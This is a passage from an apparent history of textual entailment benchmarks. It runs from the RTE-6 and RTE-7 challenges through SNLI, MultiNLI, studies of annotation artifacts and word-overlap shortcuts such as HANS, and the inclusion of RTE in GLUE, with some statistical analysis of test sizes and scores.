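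The task is based on the needs of summarisation programs. Finding all the sentences that entail a statement can help these programs avoid repetition and judge how important the statement is, since important statements tend to come up often. For RTE-6, the organisers took most of the hypotheses from summaries by the ten best programs in another contest at the Text Analysis Conference. In that contest, programs summarised what ten articles on a topic added for a reader assumed to have read ten earlier ones. The hypotheses came from the later articles, and the entailment systems searched the earlier ones.

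The organisers split long summary sentences into simple statements. From one sentence about the drug Vioxx, they made three hypotheses: that Merck is its maker, that the US drug regulator approved it in 1999, and that Merck withdrew it from the market. They left out the month of the withdrawal so that more sentences would entail the third hypothesis.

### The effect of natural frequencies

In the 2009 pilot, annotators judged every sentence in the articles against every hypothesis on the same topic. From RTE-6 onward, the organisers entered each hypothesis as a query in Lucene, an open-source search engine, and kept only the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Three annotators then judged all 100. In the RTE-7 test they made 22,426 judgments, of which 1,308 (5.8%) were positive.

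A system that is right about 75% of the entailing sentences and 75% of the others would have been among the best in most of the earlier challenges. On the RTE-7 test, its results would look like this:

| | Entailing sentences | Other sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 1,308 | 21,118 | 22,426 |
| Accepted by the system | 981 | 5,280 | 6,261 |

The precision is 981/6,261, or about 16%, so roughly five out of six sentences the system returns are wrong. Its F-measure is 0.26, or 26 on the organisers' scale of 0 to 100 for these tasks. To reach a precision of 50% while finding as many entailing sentences, the system would have to correctly reject more than 95% of the non-entailing ones.

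The best system in RTE-7 had a precision of 47% and a recall of 49%. These figures imply that it wrongly accepted about 3.4% of the non-entailing sentences and missed about half of the entailing ones. Its accuracy would have been about 93.8%, slightly less than the 94.2% that a system would have scored by returning nothing. The organisers therefore ranked systems by F-measure.

A share of 5.8% is more realistic than 50%, but it still depends partly on how the organisers built the test. In RTE-7 they left out some hypotheses that had no entailing sentence, and took 77 of the 269 hypotheses directly from the articles that systems had to search. Those 77 would normally have at least one entailing sentence each, the one they came from. A longer candidate list would have lowered the share, because Lucene ranks last the sentences that have the least in common with the hypothesis.

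In trials, Lucene's first 100 results contained about 80% of the entailing sentences. The other 20% probably included many of the harder cases, since Lucene searches for words from the hypothesis. Recall scores in RTE-6 and RTE-7 don't count these missed sentences. If the 80% figure also holds for the RTE-7 test, the best system found only about 39% of the entailing sentences in the articles.

The organisers had previously discarded disputed pairs, but now the annotators reviewed their judgments to correct mistakes, leaving only real disagreements. The kappa after this step was about 0.98, which cannot fairly be compared with the 0.75 of RTE-3. In 2009 the organisers had to remove a whole topic from the test because agreement on it was hard to reach.

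### Systems against a search engine

The organisers also used Lucene as a baseline. They took its first 5, 10, 15 or 20 sentences for each hypothesis and treated all of them as entailing. The table gives the best of these baselines for each year:

| | 2009 pilot | RTE-6 (2010) | RTE-7 (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| Hypotheses | 81 | 243 | 269 |
| Hypotheses without an entailing sentence | 0 | 100 | 83 |
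| Positive judgments | 800 of 17,280 (4.6%) | 945 of 19,972 (4.7%) | 1,308 of 22,426 (5.8%) |
| Best system (F-measure) | 45.6 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Median team (F-measure) | 30.2 | 36.1 | 41.9 |
| Search engine (F-measure) | 47.2 | 34.6 | 37.4 |

In the 2009 pilot, no system did better than taking the first ten search results. Bar-Ilan came closest, with 45.6. The comparison slightly favours the search engine, because the organisers report the cut-off that scored best on the test data. With only the first five results, it would have scored 40.3.

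A year later the best score had risen by 2.4 points and the search engine's had fallen by 12.6, which put the best system more than 13 points ahead. Bentivogli and colleagues saw this as a notable improvement, but much of the change is due to the new data. In 2009 every hypothesis had at least one entailing sentence, and the average was about ten. In RTE-6 the average was about four, and 100 hypotheses had none.

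The baseline always returned five sentences, so it made 500 of its 841 mistakes on those 100 hypotheses, for which the right answer was to return nothing. An entailment system can return nothing, which is useful because people often ask about things that a set of documents does not mention. The lead over the search engine is therefore real, but it is weak evidence that systems had become much better at recognising entailment within a year.

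The rise from RTE-6 to RTE-7 is a little more convincing because the task stayed almost the same. The best score did not change, but the median score rose by nearly 6 points, compared with about 3 for the baseline.

Matching words still worked well. The winner of RTE-6 rewrote the grammatical structure of H with entailment rules before comparing it with T. The runner-up, less than half a point behind, relied on matching words, with the help of dictionaries and a program for resolving references. None of the RTE-6 systems used logical proof. In RTE-7, a team that measured word overlap scored 45.0, three points below the winner.

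Nine of the 17 RTE-6 systems described in reports used tools to work out what expressions like "the Texan" refer to. Only three ablation tests measured the effect of such a tool. Removing it lowered the F-measure by 0.17 points in one test and raised it by an average of 1.21 points in the other two. These results suggest that the tools' mistakes cancelled out much of their benefit, though three tests are too few to show that the tools were useless.

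The results for WordNet were better than in RTE-5. Removing it lowered the score in 14 of 22 tests, by an average of 7.5 points, and raised it in 8, by an average of only 1.4. In RTE-7, removing it usually made little difference, although one system lost almost 10 points.

The founders had hoped for a shared entailment engine. A general engine was available by RTE-7, but its results depended heavily on how a team set it up. Two teams built their systems on the same open-source package, EDITS, which measures the edit distance between T and H. One used an evolutionary algorithm to find good settings and scored 44.1. The other added rules based on how closely words are related and scored 14.7.

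### Detecting new information

RTE-6 and RTE-7 also had a novelty subtask, in which a system had to decide whether each hypothesis from the later articles was new, because a program that summarises the latest news should leave out what the reader already knows. A hypothesis counted as new if the system found no sentence in the earlier articles that entailed it.

The best system in RTE-7 had an F-measure of 90.95 for recognising new statements, compared with 78.5 for calling every statement new. The underlying counts, which follow from its precision and recall, are easier to interpret:

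| | New statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| In the test | 195 | 107 |
| Kept by the system | 186 | 28 |
| Removed by the system | 9 | 79 |

The system would therefore have removed about three quarters of the repetition and lost about one in twenty new statements. This is a much better result than in the main task, partly because a system needs to find just one entailing sentence to show that a statement is not new. The best system at detecting novelty found only 21% of the entailing sentences.

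In RTE-6 the best F-measure was 82.9, against a baseline of 66.9. The best score rose 8 points the following year, but this overstates the improvement, because the share of new statements in the test also rose, from 50% to 65%, which makes a high F-measure easier to reach.

The organisers also tested this on the output of a summarisation program. *The Sixth Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Giampiccolo and colleagues, 2010), the slides of their talk on RTE-6, reports results on 65 statements from the best program's summaries. Only 30 of the statements were new, and the other 35 repeated old news. The best entailment run kept 29 of the new statements and removed 25 of the repeated ones. The sample is small, and the organisers picked the run after seeing the scores. They also did not have anyone judge the shortened summaries, which might have read badly or left out background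 that a reader needed.

### Checking other systems' answers

Entailment can also be used to check another program's output, a use that later became important for text written by language models. The Answer Validation Exercise tried this for question answering at CLEF from 2006 to 2008. The *Overview of the CLEF 2006 Multilingual Question Answering Track* describes turning the question and answer into a statement and checking whether the text entails it, the same check the founders had illustrated with "The Scream".

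The web page for the *Answer Validation Exercise*, which the Spanish university UNED organised, gives the example question "Who was Yasser Arafat?" The proposed answer is "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman", and the supporting text is a news report in which President Clinton appeals to "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman Yasser Arafat". A system had to accept or reject each proposed answer and choose one accepted answer per question. UNED could then compare the system's choices with the answers of the question-answering systems. This comparison comes closer to measuring the benefit for an application than a score on separate pairs does.

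The answers came from real systems, so many were wrong. UNED's Spanish training collection has 2,804 pairs from earlier contests, of which only 24% are correct. Accepting every answer in it would give an F-measure of 0.39. In *Information Synthesis for Answer Validation*, Wang and Neumann (2008) reached 0.64 in English and 0.61 in German with an existing RTE system. They used different test sets, so 0.39 is only a rough point of comparison. Wang and Neumann also had to add components that analysed the question and recognised names, much as Harabagiu and Hickl had to retrain their system before using it for question answering.

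In RTE-6 and RTE-7, the organisers tried the same kind of check on facts that information-extraction programs had collected for a database. For example, a program might propose "47" as the age of the television personality Simon Cowell and name an article as its source. The whole article became T. For H, the organisers filled in several templates to produce sentences such as "Simon Cowell is 47 years old". Some of these sentences were ungrammatical, like "Simon Cowell comes from British", and the organisers did not correct them.

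| | RTE-6 | RTE-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 3 | 2 |
| Share of proposed facts that were correct | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Accepting everything (F-measure) | 16.1 | 12.1 |
| Best general system (F-measure) | 25.5 | 19.0 |
| Best system adapted to the kinds of fact (F-measure) | 33.1 | 18.3 |

The best RTE-7 system had a precision of 11.8% and a recall of 49.1%. It rejected about three quarters of the wrong facts but also half of the correct ones, and nearly nine out of ten facts that it accepted were wrong. The organisers took its lead over the baseline as a sign that such a filter could be useful. A database with so many errors would not be useful, but the share of wrong facts among the candidates was unusually high because they came from many extraction programs, including weak ones. A filter for one good program would start from a higher share of correct facts.

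The task also departed from pure entailment by requiring systems to ignore tense, because the database had no place for dates. If an article reported that a man had lived in Tucson "before relocating to Phoenix", the correct label for "Chris Simcox lives in Tucson, Ariz." was still entailment. Long documents were another difficulty, and RTE-6 competitors complained that the test took longer to process than they had expected.

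In RTE-6, one team scored 17.2 with its general system and 33.1 after adapting it by hand with rules for each kind of fact. In RTE-7, however, the same team's adapted system did slightly worse than its general one.

The organisers concluded after RTE-7 that entailment systems may play "an important and effective role" in applications. The evidence is fairly good for removing repetition and choosing among answers, where a system often has several chances to find support or only has to choose between a few candidates. It is weak for checking individual facts against long documents. In both RTE subtasks, the organisers scored decisions about single statements, so the results do not measure how much the systems would have improved a finished summary or database.

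### After RTE-7

RTE-7 was the last yearly challenge of the original series. The number of teams had fallen from 26 in 2008 to 13, and the organisers found no significant new methods in that year's systems. They did not announce an end to the series, and they still wanted to try entailment in other applications.

Giampiccolo's *CALL FOR PARTICIPATION* (2012) invited researchers to an "8th Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge", which was also a contest in grading students' answers. It took place in 2013 as part of SemEval, a series of shared tests of language analysis. The student's answer served as T and the teacher's reference answer as H, so an answer was correct if it entailed the reference.

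Nine teams took part in *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013). Systems could classify student answers using two or three labels, as in earlier challenges, or five: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, and outside the subject. A tutoring program needs these distinctions because it should respond to each differently. It can ask a student to add to an incomplete answer, but a student who has contradicted the reference answer needs to change theirs.

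The dataset site Hugging Face has examples from a science lesson in which pupils explained how they had separated salt from water. The reference answer is "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt." The answer "The water dried up" is labelled "correct", even though it does not mention salt. The question already mentions the salt, so a system that compared only the two answers could easily mislabel it. An answer about leaving a little water in a cup overnight is labelled "partially correct incomplete", presumably because it describes the method but not what happens to the water.

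The task also tested whether systems could handle new material. Hugging Face's *SciEntsBank* page, which covers one of the two parts of the data, lists 4,969 training answers and three test sets: 540 new answers to questions used in training, 733 answers to new questions, and 4,562 answers from new subject areas. A system that had just learned which words appear in good answers to a particular question could do well only on the first test set.

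In a smaller pilot, systems had to recognise partial entailment by deciding whether an answer supported a particular part of the reference answer. *UKP-BIU* describes an entry that combined text-similarity measures with an entailment system and clearly beat a strong baseline. Partial entailment suits teaching better than a single yes or no, since a pupil may have understood one step of an explanation and not another.

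Work on a common engine continued in EXCITEMENT, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2014 and aimed to use entailment to analyse messages from customers. Its members released an open-source platform that brought together existing engines, including Bar-Ilan's BIUTEE and the EDITS package. Developers could replace an engine or knowledge source without rebuilding the rest. The platform supported English, German and Italian, and the project had the RTE-3 pairs translated into German and Italian so that researchers could test the platform in all three languages.

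Other contests had already used the task in languages besides English. The Answer Validation Exercise covered languages including Basque and Greek, and EVALITA, an Italian evaluation campaign, included textual entailment in 2009, using the same terms and scoring methods as the PASCAL challenges. In 2011 the Japanese evaluation forum NTCIR began a similar series for Japanese and Chinese.

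## 2013 to 2018: from hundreds of pairs to hundreds of thousands

The test sets of RTE-1 to RTE-5 had between 600 and 1,000 pairs each. Their size limited how precisely researchers could measure a system's performance and how much a system could learn from the data. Researchers later got far larger sets by paying people to write pairs, and then found that a program could often guess the answers without reading the text.

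### What 800 pairs can measure

A test set is a sample of all the pairs that annotators could have produced in the same way. If a system would get a share p of all those pairs right, its score on n of them, chosen at random, has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and lies within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. For an accuracy of 75% on 800 pairs, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 800) = 0.0153, and the margin is 1.96 × 0.0153 = 0.030, or 3 points. The system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 78%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, because n is under a square root. With 10,000 pairs the margin is about 0.85 points.

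Two systems that take the same test are easier to compare, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Let a be the number of pairs that only the first system gets right, and b the number that only the second gets right. If the systems were equally good, a and b would differ by more than 1.96 × √(a + b) only about one time in twenty. On 800 pairs, this gives the following thresholds:

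| Pairs that exactly one system gets right | Smallest convincing lead | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 pairs | 1.75 |
| 200 | 28 pairs | 3.5 |
| 300 | 34 pairs | 4.25 |

The last row is the expected result for two systems that are each about 75% accurate and make independent errors. A lead of 2 points, or 16 pairs, is therefore convincing if one system is a slightly changed version of the other, but not if the two work very differently.

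In RTE-5, the second- and third-placed groups scored 68.5% and 67.0% on 600 pairs, a difference of 9 pairs. That difference would be convincing evidence that the second-placed system was better only if the two systems disagreed on no more than 21 pairs, which is unlikely for systems from different groups.

### The cost of a pair

The RTE sets stayed small because experts made them by hand. Bentivogli and colleagues report that an expert working on RTE-5 created and labelled about six pairs an hour. Labelling an existing pair was much faster, at about forty an hour. Three people had to agree on each label, and the organisers discarded about 45% of the pairs, so they kept only 55% of what the experts made. These figures imply the following costs:

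| | 1,200 pairs (RTE-5) | 500,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to create | 2,180 | 909,000 |
| Hours to create and label them | 364 | 151,500 |
| Hours for two more labels each | 109 | 45,500 |
| Total hours | 473 | 197,000 |

RTE-5 would have taken one person about twelve weeks of full-time work. At that rate, half a million pairs would take more than a century. Three quarters of the time goes into creating pairs, so building a much larger set required a faster way to obtain them.

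### Headlines and rewritten sentences

In 2005, researchers at MITRE wanted to recognise entailment with methods from machine translation, but these methods learn from millions of sentence pairs, and RTE-1 had only 567 development pairs. In *Generating an Entailment Corpus from News Headlines*, Burger and Ferro (2005) noticed that a headline often restates part of the story's first paragraph. Each story in a news archive therefore supplies a possible pair, with the first paragraph as T and the headline as H, and a judge can check several pairs a minute.

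The first paragraph entails the headline more often in some sources than in others. In small samples, it did so in 22 of 26 stories from the Chinese news agency Xinhua but only 8 of 26 from the *New York Times*. A larger sample lowered the estimate for Xinhua to 70%. Burger and Ferro then trained a classifier to recognise suitable stories, partly because headlines about sport and entertainment are often whimsical. They ran it on 679,000 Xinhua stories and kept the 100,000 it ranked highest. In a sample of these, 74% of the headlines followed from the first paragraph, which is not significantly better than 70%.

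About 26,000 of the 100,000 pairs are therefore probably wrong, and the set includes no deliberately non-entailed pairs, so it can help train a system but cannot test one. Burger and Ferro credited it with MITRE's shared first place in RTE-1.

SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), released in 2014, has about 10,000 pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) describes how SICK's makers used rules to rewrite existing sentences, producing hypotheses such as "Pasta is being put into a dish by a woman", and then asked workers to label the resulting pairs. The rules avoided the slow work of writing pairs by hand, but they also left patterns in the data that have nothing to do with inference. The best system in the 2014 contest on SICK reached 84.6%, about the rate at which annotators agreed with each other, so the set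 left little room to measure further progress.

### SNLI: three captions for every photograph

In 2015 Bowman, Angeli and colleagues at Stanford, including Manning, released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs, and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They wanted to train neural networks on inference. Neural networks learn their own numerical representations of words and sentences instead of relying on features that researchers choose, and this requires many examples. The group thought the RTE data was generally of high quality but too small for this purpose, with fewer than a thousand examples in each set.

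Their second complaint was that existing sets left it unclear whether the two sentences in a pair described the same event. If one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and another reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic, they contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. An annotator who never assumes a shared event will find hardly any contradictions, but one who always does will have to say that "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since one event cannot be both.

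They avoided most of these cases by making both sentences describe one photograph. For T, they took captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions. The instructions gave examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

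| The new caption had to be | Example in the instructions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | There are animals outdoors | Entailment |
| Possibly true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick | Neutral |
| Definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch | Contradiction |

"Neutral" means the same as "unknown" in the RTE challenges. Workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, so nobody had to search for suitable pairs, and the three labels were equally common from the start.

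Four other workers then labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, including the whole development and test sets. At least three of the five labels, counting the writer's own, agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. The RTE organisers kept only unanimous pairs, a rule that would have removed 42% of the checked pairs from SNLI. The writer's label was not the majority label for 8.8% of the checked pairs. Nobody checked most of the training pairs, but if the same rate holds across the training set, about 48,000 of its 550,152 labels are doubtful.

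The size made a difference at once. A neural network that reads each sentence word by word scored 77.6% on the three-way test, where always giving the most common answer scores 34%. A simpler classifier scored 78.2% with features for particular words and word pairs, but only 50.4% without them. Some patterns these features capture hold only for photographs. After just 100 examples, the classifier had learned that "playing" in T signals entailment if H contains "outside", because most of the scenes are outdoors.

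Bowman and colleagues also tested whether training on SNLI helped the network on other datasets. On SICK, with its 4,500 training pairs, training on SNLI beforehand raised accuracy from 71.3% to 80.8%. On RTE-3, with 800 training pairs, no version of the procedure gave a competitive score. They concluded that 800 examples were too few for the network to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of text. But SICK describes everyday scenes, as SNLI does, so the network also had less to adapt to, and the comparison does not separate the effect of dataset size from that of subject matter.

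Scores on the new sets are higher than those on the RTE pairs partly because the labels are less evenly divided when "neutral" and "contradiction" are merged. With the labels merged, an existing entailment system from the EXCITEMENT platform scored 75.0% on SNLI, 78.8% on SICK and 63.6% on RTE-3. Always answering "not entailed" would score 66% on SNLI and 71% on SICK, while a constant answer scores about 50% on RTE-3. The system therefore beat a constant answer by the most on RTE-3, where its accuracy was lowest.

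### MultiNLI: ten kinds of English

Captions describe what someone can see, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. By 2017 the best systems were also within a few points of human accuracy on it. Williams, Nangia and Bowman therefore built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI), described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Its 433,000 pairs cover ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fund-raising letters, fiction and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

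The method was much the same. The 387 workers read lines of text and, for each, wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The content is more varied. Verbs of belief such as "think" and "know" occur in 19% of the development pairs, compared with under 1% in SNLI, and negation occurs in 31%, compared with 5%. In one pair, T is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and H is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The gold-standard label is neutral, since people can be lacto-vegetarians for other reasons, though one of the four checkers chose entailment. Overall agreement was about the same as for SNLI.

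ESIM, a strong neural network of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI, but only about 72% on MultiNLI when trained on MultiNLI. Only five of MultiNLI's ten kinds of text occur in its training data, so the test can also measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar material. ESIM did about equally well on the familiar kinds (72.3%) and the unfamiliar ones (72.1%), but the version trained on MultiNLI scored only 60.7% on SNLI. The unfamiliar kinds may have been easy to adapt to because the same group of workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten, with much the same instructions.

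MultiNLI was part of a wider move to larger tests. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, surveyed tests of inference, broadly defined, and found that most from 2005 to 2015 were fairly small, while most later ones were much larger. Some of the later tests had more than 100,000 items, enough for neural networks to learn from.

### Guessing the answer without the text

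Whether a hypothesis (H) follows should depend on the text (T). "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about dogs running through a field, but it could follow from another caption. In 2018 two groups independently tested this dependence by training programs given only H.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a standard text classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without T as input, it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, about twice the 34.3% from always choosing the most common answer. On the two halves of MultiNLI it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

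Poliak and colleagues tried a neural network on ten datasets. The figures for MultiNLI are from its development set and the rest from test sets:

| Dataset | Origin of H | Pairs (approx.) | Commonest answer | H only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote it to fit a label | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote it to fit a label | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Template about a participant in an event | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
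| FN+ | T with one word replaced | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | Programs generated it | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | Science question and answer turned into a statement | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Rules rewrote a sentence | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo caption | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | T with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
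| DPR | T with a noun in place of a pronoun | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network gained most on SNLI, where workers wrote the hypotheses on request. It gained nothing on the four smallest datasets, where it learned to give the most common answer every time, perhaps because it had too few examples to find any pattern. These results are therefore weak evidence that those datasets' hypotheses are free of clues. A test on H alone also misses clues that involve both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues cite Lai and Hockenmaier, who found that word overlap and negation strongly predicted the label in SICK.

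Some of the network's successes without T came from learning something true about the world rather than from accidents of writing. In SPR, a typical hypothesis is that someone or something was "sentient" in an event. The network correctly accepted this for "Experts" and rejected it for "The campaign", as anyone could from general knowledge. Such pairs are still a poor test of entailment, because a reader would give the same answer with any T.

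In SNLI, many of the clues are single words. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word w points to a label l with

p(l | w) = hypotheses with both w and l / all hypotheses with w

If words carried no information, this would be about 0.33 for every label. Some of the actual values were much higher:

| Word in H | Hypotheses with the word | Commonest label | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
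| Nobody | 52 | Contradiction | 100% |
| sleeping | 108 | Contradiction | 88% |
| tall | 44 | Neutral | 93% |
| because | 23 | Neutral | 83% |
| instrument | 20 | Entailment | 90% |

These words reflect how people do a repetitive task quickly. Someone who is asleep cannot be doing anything else, so "sleeping" contradicts almost any caption about an activity. Adding a reason or a detail such as someone's height makes a sentence that might be true, while replacing "guitar" with "instrument" makes one that must be true. Length is another clue, since entailed hypotheses in SNLI tend to be short and neutral ones long.

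Gururangan and colleagues traced some of the habits to the instructions. The example of an entailed caption contains "animals" and "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. The neutral example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", as many workers' neutral sentences do. These examples were shown to 2,500 people and may have shaped a good part of the data.

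To find out how much ordinary systems benefited, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" pairs, which their classifier had labelled correctly from H alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The best of the three neural networks they tested, DIIN, had these scores:

| | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
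| MultiNLI, unfamiliar kinds of text | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

They concluded that the networks rely heavily on artefacts and that most of their success comes from the easy pairs. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because easy pairs make up 67% of all the SNLI pairs and about 72% of those DIIN answered correctly. A network that used only the classifier's clues would also get every hard pair wrong, so DIIN must have made considerable use of T to score 72.7% on them. The gap of about 21 points between easy and hard pairs is better evidence of reliance on artefacts, though some hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons, such as a doubtful label.

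Deleting the easy pairs would not solve the problem. If researchers remove the contradictions that contain "no", the word will then appear mostly in entailed and neutral pairs and become a clue to those labels. In RTE-1, the organisers' efforts to make word overlap less useful similarly turned near-copies into a sign of non-entailment. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across labels, or warning workers as they write when a sentence's label is too easy to guess.

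Replacing the workers with language models doesn't remove the artefacts either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that programs given only H again did well on three sets of hypotheses written by large language models. A program trained on one model's hypotheses also did better on those from other models than on SNLI, so hypotheses from language models may share patterns of their own.

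### Word overlap as a shortcut

A program that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that neural networks had learned to accept any H whose words all occur in T, as the word-counting programs of 2005 did. They looked at two narrower versions of the same rule as well:

| Rule a network might follow | T | H that it would wrongly accept |
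|---|---|---|
| Accept H if all its words are in T | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Accept H if it is an unbroken string of words from T | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Accept H if it is a complete grammatical unit of T | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

MultiNLI's training set has few examples that would push a network to learn anything better. The first rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong answer for 261, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, T contains a negation that H lacks, and a network could handle those by learning a second shortcut for negation.

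McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, in which the rules are right exactly half the time. For each rule they wrote five sentence patterns where it works and five where it fails, and they generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern, for a total of 30,000. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because a network might otherwise reject a sentence like "The book read the student" for being odd.

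They tested four networks trained on MultiNLI. One was BERT, a Google language model already trained on a very large amount of text, which scored 84% on MultiNLI. All four were nearly always right when H followed from T. When it did not, they were usually right less than 10% of the time, although guessing would give 50%. BERT did best on the first rule, partly because it rejected 39% of cases like the one in which T was "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and H was "The actor saw the doctor". But it never rejected a pair in which two people had changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The program that Kouylekov and Magnini used to compare parse trees in 2005 could detect such a swap.

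HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers, however, were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were not following the networks' shortcut.

The main cause seems to have been the training data. Other research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training set by about 8%, adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI. But it generalised only partly from these examples. In one experiment, the added pairs included passive sentences that did not entail H but none that did. BERT then rejected every test pair in which a passive sentence did entail H, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut, that passives never entail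 H.

Pairs in which T contains every word of H make up only 0.6% of the MultiNLI training set, so these results do not mean that overlap accounts for much of BERT's 84%. If the test set is similar, a network that got all such pairs wrong would lose less than a percentage point. An ordinary test score therefore barely reflects this fault, and researchers would have to test for it with pairs made for the purpose.

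### Shortcuts in the RTE sets

The RTE pairs had artefacts too, and the known ones mostly involve overlap. Like Bentivogli and colleagues, Bill MacCartney used a simple program that looked only at words to compare the early sets. He found RTE-2 about 4% easier than RTE-1, and RTE-3 about 9% easier, according to Poliak's *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020).

Poliak also cites studies which found that, in the early sets, sentence structure alone was a strong clue to the answer. This is less clearly a fault. The Microsoft linguists who examined RTE-1, for example, compared the grammar of T with that of H. A system that identifies who defeated whom from such a comparison is making one of the inferences the test was meant to measure.

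Clues in H alone are harder to assess, because the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested include none from the RTE challenges. The RTE data may still contain such clues. The annotators shortened H to make summarisation pairs entailed, so length could be a clue, as it is in SNLI. Many hypotheses are also true or false in the real world. In RTE-5, for example, "'The Grapes of Wrath' was written by Steinbeck" is entailed, and "Volvo is a car manufacturer from Finland" is contradicted. A program with enough general knowledge could guess both labels without reading T. It would get others wrong, such as the statement that Shandong is not far from Henan, which is true but labelled unknown.

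Small sets also make such clues hard to detect. A program given only H would have to learn the pattern from about 800 training pairs, then score above 53.5% on 800 test pairs to rule out luck. SNLI's artefacts were easy to find partly because the dataset is so large.

### Pairs from applications and pairs written to order

The RTE organisers took what a question-answering or extraction system had returned and asked whether T supported it, a method Poliak calls recasting. The makers of SNLI started from the label and asked a worker to invent a sentence to fit it, which Poliak calls eliciting. Recasting ties each pair to a decision that some application has to make. Eliciting produced pairs without that connection, since no application needs to know whether a photograph of two dogs could also show puppies chasing a stick.

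This advantage of the RTE pairs was limited, because scores on them did not carry over to applications either, and most competitors built systems for the pairs themselves. Poliak likewise complains that researchers using SNLI and MultiNLI mainly competed for the top of a ranking, although the task's founders had proposed it as a way to compare systems with different purposes.

Pairs written to order were most valuable as training material. In 2017 Conneau and colleagues trained a network on SNLI and MultiNLI to represent sentences, and Williams and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed all earlier models on a group of other language tasks. The 800 development pairs of an RTE challenge would have been too few for this training. An artefact also does less harm in training data than in a test, provided the data contains enough other examples to learn from.

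The large sets reduced sampling error but not bias from the way the pairs were collected. On SNLI's 10,000 test pairs, a one-point lead is convincing as long as one system is right and the other wrong on no more than about 2,600 of them. But the leading system may only be better at detecting words like "sleeping", and collecting more pairs in the same way would not reveal this. Poliak and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers always report the score of a version given only H. That score would not have revealed the overlap shortcut, which researchers found by using invented sentence pairs to test one kind of difficulty at a time. Zaenen and colleagues had asked the RTE organisers for pairs like these in 2005.

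## 2018 to 2021: the old pairs inside GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018 the RTE pairs came back into wide use as part of a larger test, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets and set up a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their average score. Four of the nine tasks are about inference: RTE, MultiNLI and two that Wang and colleagues adapted from other tests. In one of the adapted tasks, a system receives a question and a sentence from Wikipedia and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. The remaining tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is favourable.

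The founders of the RTE challenges had proposed entailment as a single task underlying many applications. In GLUE, performance on the pairs from their challenges made up one ninth of the total score.

### Four challenges in one task

Wang and colleagues merged the data from RTE-1, RTE-2, RTE-3 and RTE-5. They left out RTE-4 because it was not publicly available. They also left out RTE-6 and RTE-7 because those challenges involved searching documents for entailing sentences, which does not fit the usual task of classifying one pair at a time.

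| | Original development pairs | Original test pairs |
|---|---|---|
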